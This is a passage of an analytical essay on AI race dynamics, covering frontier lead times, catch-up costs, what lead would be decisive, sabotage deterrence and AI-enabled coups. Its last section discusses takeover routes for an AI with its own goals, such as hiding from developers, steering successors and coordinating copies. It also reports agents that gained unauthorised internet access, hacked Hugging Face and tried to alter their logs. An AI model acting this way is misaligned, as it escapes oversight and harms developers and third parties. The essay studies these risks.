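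The leading companies employ thousands of people, who are unlikely to all stay silent about a breakthrough for a year. But they don't all have to know, especially if AI does most of the research. Rumours of rapid progress would probably get out before the details did. Rivals would then learn that an advance was possible and have more reason to look for it, but they would still have to find it. A government that wanted to intervene might start asking questions because of a rumour alone.

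### How long have leads lasted?

Epoch AI has checked which model scored highest on its capabilities index at each point since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

These figures are for individual models, but a company's lead continues when it replaces its own top model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 took over, and OpenAI as a company led for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is too small to be statistically meaningful. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026 and so did not displace GPT-5.5 Pro, which had 161.3, but the uncertainty in both scores is several points, so either could be the better model.

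Companies with less compute are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of their lag, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates it for cyber tasks.

| Models and ability | Lag behind the leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, general (October 2025) | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight, general (January to May 2026) | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
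| Open-weight, cyber (most of 2025) | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Open-weight, cyber (mid-2026) | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight, cyber (October 2026) | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese, general (since 2023) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

AISI's range for 2026 comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI used fewer networks than short tasks and considers them weaker evidence. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

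The real gap may be larger than these lags suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare their models for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of this difference may be an error, because private tests often use open models hosted by outside companies, some of which run them badly.

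Like *Agreements Have a Clock*, these estimates measure the lag backward, by how long ago closed models reached the level open models have now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index, in which GLM-5.2 scored 51 points and matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already had 60. In Epoch AI's index, the average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Open models may therefore need considerably longer than four months to reach the leaders' present level.

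### How fast does catching up get cheaper?

Aaron Scher works on the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly the training compute needed to catch up to a given benchmark score had fallen. The median across scores was a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average that emphasized higher scores was about 60-fold. Scher forecast a 20-fold drop for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

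If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell 20-fold a year, a rival with a tenth of the compute the leader used could match the leader's original model after about nine months. At 200-fold a year, this would take five months, and at 2-fold, more than three years. The leader would have developed better models in the meantime.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thought the method was unreliable because the results for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. He also suspected two models with unusually wasteful training had distorted the result. Scher repeated the calculation without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. But he agreed that the older estimate of threefold a year was too low for catching up,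 and his own forecast for one score implied a drop of about 13-fold.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. It warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Scher's figure includes whatever rivals gained from distillation, so if leaders stopped selling their best models, the compute needed to catch up might fall more slowly.

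### Unreleased models and automated research

All of these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it only in April 2025, and for most of that time the weaker o1 topped Epoch AI's record. In 2026, Epoch AI listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and an unreleased Google system for mathematics but gave neither a score.

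The gap between release dates misstates the leader's real lead when companies wait for different lengths of time before releasing a model. Suppose the leader holds each model for four months before release and an open-weight developer holds its own for one. If an equally capable open model comes out four months after the leader's, its developer reached that level seven months after the leader did. If both hold their models for the same time, the gap between release dates is accurate.

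Past lags may also be a poor guide to what happens once AI does most of the research. AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the recent jump in cyber ability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI expects leaders to soon be able to speed up their research noticeably by running more copies of the best AI than their rivals can. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute stays the same. A follower that spent three months on a training run would also fall further behind, because the leader would make more progress in that time.

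Automation would help followers too. Much of the work of copying an advance is testing guesses about how the leader did it, and automated researchers could do this quickly. Rivals could use open-weight models even if every leader stopped selling access to its own. But they would need chips to run those models, and Sytsma argues that a leader's advantage in infrastructure can keep growing even when its technology spreads fairly freely.

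Keeping advances secret would hurt some rivals more than others. A company that depends on answers from the leader's models and has a tenth of its compute would probably fall further behind. A competitor with a similar number of chips and its own automated researchers would lose much less. Since 2024, the lead has mostly moved among a few well-funded American companies. These companies can do their own research and have the least need to copy, so the leader would still have to outpace them even if it stopped every leak.

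## How large a lead would be decisive?

A company that outpaced its rivals and kept its secrets would have the best AI in the world, but that alone would not give it control. How long a lead it needed would depend on how long it took to turn the AI's abilities into something others could not resist, such as weapons, wealth or political influence. It would have to do this before its rivals caught up or stepped in.

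Suppose the leader needs C months to turn its AI into overwhelming power. A follower gets an equally good AI L months after the leader, then needs D months to build a defence with it. The leader wins if C is smaller than L + D. If the lead is three months and the defence takes six, the leader has nine months, so a six-month plan succeeds and a two-year plan fails. Faster research can shorten all three periods, but not equally, because each also includes work other than research.

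### Bostrom's technology races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared how long a takeoff would last with how far ahead the leading project would be at the start. If the takeoff lasts hours or weeks, the first project will probably finish before a second one starts its own. If it lasts decades, several projects have time to begin their own. He thought either outcome was possible for a takeoff lasting months or years.

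He looked at earlier technologies to judge how large a lead to expect. China kept the secret of silk for thousands of years and that of porcelain for about a thousand, but technologies spread much faster now. The races between the United States and the Soviet Union are closer to the case of AI:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
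| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

Some of these gaps understate how far behind the follower was. The Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 had a weaker design than the American one, and the first American in space did not go into orbit. Bostrom concluded that a leader would typically be a few months to a few years ahead. A two-week takeoff would fit within every gap in the table, while a two-year takeoff would fit only within the gap for the atomic bomb.

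The races are reasonable evidence about how long leads last, but none of the winners dominated the world. Bostrom's view that the first project would probably win therefore depends on a fast takeoff, and on superintelligence being much more useful for gaining power than any of these technologies.

### Would a lead of months be like a lead of decades?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, estimated that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be decisive. He thought a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world in the past, and he divided it by 10 and by 100 because Christiano had said the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage in such a future at 30% or more, though he later withdrew the argument.

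He supported the 30-year figure by imagining armies that travel through time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 Elo points stronger than the whole world had been around 1910, which would give it about a 90% chance of winning. He also noted that new designs made existing warships obsolete several times between 1850 and the First World War, and that small, technologically advanced nations had beaten much larger empires.

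A reader doubted that Germany could have kept its tanks running in 1910, because the oil wells, steelworks and trade needed to supply them did not yet exist on a large enough scale. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its supplies ran out, or would have rebuilt its economy within a year or two. The same reader mentioned the American war in Afghanistan. The United States failed to achieve its political goals there despite having far better weapons than its opponents, who fought mostly with arms from the Soviet war of the 1980s. The lead needed to control a country may be very different in size from the lead needed to win battles.

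The warships are limited evidence because Kokotajlo's argument supposes that one country stayed 30 years ahead, and none of the major naval powers managed that. Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete when it entered service in 1906, but Germany had a comparable ship three years later. Countries with shipyards and steelworks switched to each new design and began competing again.

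His best example is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred soldiers and had taken the Aztec capital by August 1521. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also compares a nation that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors. The conquest shows that a tiny group can win without a larger economy than its opponent's. But Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. A small AI project might also find allies, but it could not count on its opponents being as divided or unprepared.

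Dividing by 10 or 100 is also too simple if some work can't be accelerated. Suppose a new weapon takes five years to design and three years to produce in useful numbers. The whole program takes less than ten months if both stages become ten times as fast, but three and a half years if only design does. In the second case, the lead a country needs would shrink much less than Kokotajlo's calculation implies.

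Kokotajlo also made an arithmetic error. He wrote that a lead that had shrunk to six months would equal 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. It would match his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

### The American nuclear monopoly

For four years, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It also had the world's largest economy and had just won a world war. Yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The United States responded by flying in food and coal.

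One reason is that the United States had few bombs. Its stockpile grew from 9 in mid-1946 to 13 a year later and about 50 by mid-1948. These could have destroyed cities, but they probably could not have stopped the Soviet army from occupying western Europe. The American armed forces had also shrunk from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in two years, so they could hardly have occupied the Soviet Union after bombing it. By common estimates, the United States had about 300 bombs in 1950 and the Soviet Union had five. The American advantage in numbers was much greater after the monopoly ended, when attacking had become more dangerous.

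American leaders also had little wish to rule the world by force. In 1946 they offered to give up their bombs once an international authority controlled all atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should threaten war to make the Soviets accept, but the government never did. Historians can't be sure whether an all-out American effort would have succeeded. By Bostrom's definition, the ability to dominate the world would count as a decisive strategic advantage even if it were never used.

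Physicists who knew how to build an atomic bomb still had to make plutonium for each one, while a company can copy a finished AI onto any suitable computer in minutes. Copying removes much of the delay in using an AI lead for work done on computers, but it does little for a plan that needs factories, aircraft or soldiers.

### Cyber operations and new weapons

Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, most obviously in cyberspace. They also suggest that people with privileged access to the best AI could gain power politically, by manipulating key decision-makers or replacing the officials whose cooperation a government needs. They name several things that could prevent these outcomes. Other countries might obtain similar AI in time, AI might help defenders more than attackers, and new technologies might still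 have to wait for experiments, regulators and specialized materials. AI might also become superhuman at some tasks long before it does at others, which would give everyone else longer to respond.

Cyber operations have the shortest physical delays because they need no new factories. But attackers still have to find a way into each important system, and defenders can use AI to find and repair the same weaknesses. Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence can keep pace with each other, although organizations may be slow to install the repairs.

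The political scientist James Fearon doubts that cyberattacks could disarm a nuclear power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that countries already keep much of their nuclear weapons systems disconnected from outside networks and could isolate them further. Disabling communications would also protect the attacker only temporarily, so it would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The leading AI developer could still gain from a smaller attack. If it were three months ahead and delayed a rival's AI research by six months, its lead would grow to nine months.

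New weapons take longer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists what supporters of the dominance doctrine expect from superintelligence, including huge drone swarms and defences that would make nuclear retaliation impossible. One supporter, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, imagines robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Building that many would first require an enormous industry. Fearon adds that even a brilliant weapon design has to go through production lines, military training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another.

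His main point is that a nuclear power doesn't need to match its opponent to deter it. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule fraction of its economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely risky. To remove this protection, an attacker would have to destroy almost every weapon at once, including those on submarines and mobile launchers, or intercept almost every weapon used in retaliation. If it had to destroy 100 weapons and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. It could not rehearse the whole attack, so it might not know its real chances. Defenders could make the task harder with decoys, or deliver weapons by means other than missiles.

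Fearon may underestimate what a far more intelligent system could invent, and he admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds. But supporters of the dominance doctrine have to show that such an invention is possible and that the leader could build enough of it before a rival responded. Their case is stronger when the rival has no nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he expects advanced AI to give similar advantages to whoever uses it first.

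A military advantage from AI may be brief. A commentary in Lawfare argues that even before the digital era, new weapons soon spread to other countries with the means to build them, and that AI-based weapons will probably spread faster. This is a good reason to expect a small battlefield advantage to disappear, but it is a weaker reason if the first country to have a weapon can use it to stop others from building their own.

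### Growth, persuasion and capture from within

A leader might also try to outgrow everyone else. If a country with 25% of world output doubled its economy every year while the others stood still, it would produce more than all of them together within two years. A company with a thousandth of world output would need ten years at the same rate. Both would have to build power stations, mines and factories, and persuade customers and workers to change what they do. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* focuses on this last point and describes the contest between the United States and China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. A country could have better AI than its rival and still fall behind because its businesses adopt it slowly.

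Economic dominance would not automatically bring military dominance. Sytsma's model shows how one economy might become 100 times as large as another, but Fearon argues that even massive growth would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed opponent. The richer country could still buy influence, dominate trade and leave its rival with little say in the world's affairs, which might be enough to make its lead decisive for some purposes.

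Persuasion needs almost no equipment. An AI could hold millions of conversations at once, or study a few important people and adapt its arguments to each. If it tried to persuade the public, it would still have to wait for elections, and people who noticed the campaign might turn against it. Influencing a few decision-makers could be faster, but they have advisers, opponents and successors. Even a president the AI had convinced would probably meet resistance if he suddenly ordered the army to obey a company.

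That resistance might disappear if AI did the work of soldiers and officials. Davidson and two colleagues, whom Fearon cites, describe an AI-enabled coup in which company leaders, a head of state or military officers control an AI workforce loyal only to them. Past coups needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse or warn others. Chan and colleagues likewise expect automating key state functions to reduce the human support someone needs to seize power.

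A small group would need a shorter lead by this route, because it would take over an existing state instead of building one. Its AI might not need to be better than the best foreign systems, as long as nobody at home could stop it. But the government would first have to hand over a large share of its work to AI, which takes time to approve, buy and install. The group would also have to hide its control of these systems from the people who test them. After taking over one country, it would still face others with armies and nuclear weapons.

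### Is a company different from a country?

Christiano accepted part of Kokotajlo's argument. He thought a major power might well pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress sped up. He was much more skeptical that a company could do the same. He argued that a single project with more compute than all others combined, in an economy dominated by AI, would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and he would call that a coalition of states rather than a project.

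Like Hanson, Christiano expected a company that kept its inventions to itself to fall behind those that traded. Kokotajlo replied that investors might support a secretive company for several years, as Google had supported DeepMind through large losses. Christiano's argument is stronger if AI is making the whole economy grow quickly, because an investor large enough to fund the leading project one year might be too small a few years later.

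The time a project needs also depends on its starting size. Another reader pointed out that an AI project spending a billion dollars a year in 2019 was about 1/100,000 of the world economy, or 17 doublings from matching it. Anthropic's annualized revenue is now more than $65 billion, roughly 1/2,000 of world output, which leaves about 11 doublings. Kokotajlo replied to the reader that Cortés had also started with a tiny fraction of the resources of the country he conquered. This is a fair warning against measuring power by income alone, but Cortés's soldiers brought steel weapons and horses with them, whereas a company would have to buy or build its weapons where its own government could see.

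A decisive lead seems more plausible for a company and its government together than for the company alone, because a government can tax its whole economy, pay for a project that sells nothing, and use an army it already has. Kokotajlo suggested government funding as another way his scenario could happen.

### Could others stop the leader in time?

Governments might intervene before it is clear whether a company's lead will become decisive. The company's own government could take over the project, limit its use of chips or force it to share its models with competitors. It can send officials to a data center in a day, but deciding to do so might take months of legal and political argument. If it took over the project and kept the lead, other countries would face a more dangerous leader, because the government would control both the AI and an army.

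Rivals could also pool their models and chips. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work, because a large coalition has more people who might leak its secrets to the leader. He added that the second to tenth most powerful countries could often have ganged up on the strongest but usually did not. Countries have united against obvious threats, however, as in the wars against Napoleon and Hitler. A coalition might not need to build better AI if it could cut off the leader's supplies. Companies in several countries make the machines, chips and materials that AI needs, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think powerful states could block these supplies for months or years. An embargo would do little against a leader that needed only a few more weeks and could use the chips it already had.

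In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more direct threat: no major power would let a rival gain complete dominance, so it would sabotage any project that came close. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would start with milder measures, such as covert sabotage, and would move to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centers only if the project continued. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help would clearly justify disruption.

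Sabotage could matter even if it only delayed the leader. A six-month delay would turn a three-month lead into a three-month deficit if nobody sabotaged the follower in return. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, questions whether a few months of sabotage would be worth much. It may only postpone the problem if both sides keep developing superintelligence, but it can determine who gets there first when one side is just a few months ahead.

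The harder problem is knowing when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a missile attack is unmistakable and a government can usually tell who launched it. AI improves gradually, so it is unclear which step should trigger an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that a rival's progress would be harder to observe than the proposal assumes. After an attack, the leader could also move its training to another data center or rebuild the damaged one.

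The attack itself might be too dangerous to threaten. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the uncertain risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. Mowshowitz adds that states have rarely carried out such strikes, and that North Korea correctly bet nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear program.

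Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM threatens to stop a project preemptively, so the victim doesn't need to know who was responsible. They also think a threat can work without a precise trigger, since the possibility of an American nuclear response seems to deter cyberattacks even though nobody knows exactly which ones would provoke it. Their reply answers the objection about attribution better than the one about escalation, because a country that suspects its rival may retaliate without proof.

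David Abecassis argues that fully automated AI research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, saying that most projections put this at months to years. Chan and colleagues' rough estimate of 17 months for a tenfold speedup also fits the slower view. If the slower view is right, rivals a few months behind would have some time to act, if they noticed the process had begun.

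Stronger protection could make the situation more dangerous. If companies defended their data centers so well that covert sabotage no longer worked, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. A lead could also provoke an attack without being decisive. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A country might therefore start a war over an AI that could never have disarmed it.

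Other proposals rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare countermeasures to AI-enabled attacks instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Such preparations increase the time a leader needs to gain overwhelming power, so a lead that would be decisive against an unprepared rival may not be enough.

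### What if the AI acts for itself?

Kokotajlo worried that an AI with its own goals might take over the world from inside the leading project. He did not expect a group of people to do so. He thought that people who controlled such an AI might not use their advantage, or might use it only to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects.

Bostrom suggested that people with a lead might hold back because they have moral objections, fear the consequences of failure, or disagree about what to do, as American leaders did during the nuclear monopoly. An AI might have none of these reservations, and it might also coordinate its copies more easily than a government coordinates its officials. An advantage that would be harmless in an organization's hands could therefore lead to a takeover if the AI itself controlled it.

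A company's lead over its competitors would matter less in this case. The AI would need an advantage over everyone who might stop it, beginning with its own developers, and it would have to act before they noticed. A second company three months behind would help only if its AI were trustworthy and people used it for defence. If both companies had trained their AIs in similar ways, the second AI might have the same faults, or even cooperate with the first.

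An incident in July 2026 was a limited example of such coordination. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 AI agents separate cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents communicated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This is evidence that copies of an AI can work together outside their instructions, but much weaker evidence that they could keep control of anything, since both companies discovered the attack within days and OpenAI contained the agents.

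An AI would also face some of the physical delays that a country faces. It would need electricity, chips and people to maintain them until robots could, so a war that destroyed these could harm it too. It might wait and make itself useful, gaining access to more factories and government systems while its owners supplied what it lacked. During automated research, it could influence the design of its successors so that they shared its goals. Waiting would give humans longer to find the problem, but they would be handing over more power in the meantime.

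Nuclear weapons are a weaker deterrent against an AI than against a government. They deter a government by threatening people and places it wants to keep, but an AI with copies in several countries might care about neither. Other states would also have nobody to negotiate with if the AI had escaped its developers' control. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore expect even a country's allies to object if it starts fully automated AI research, since a loss of control would threaten them whichever country was ahead.
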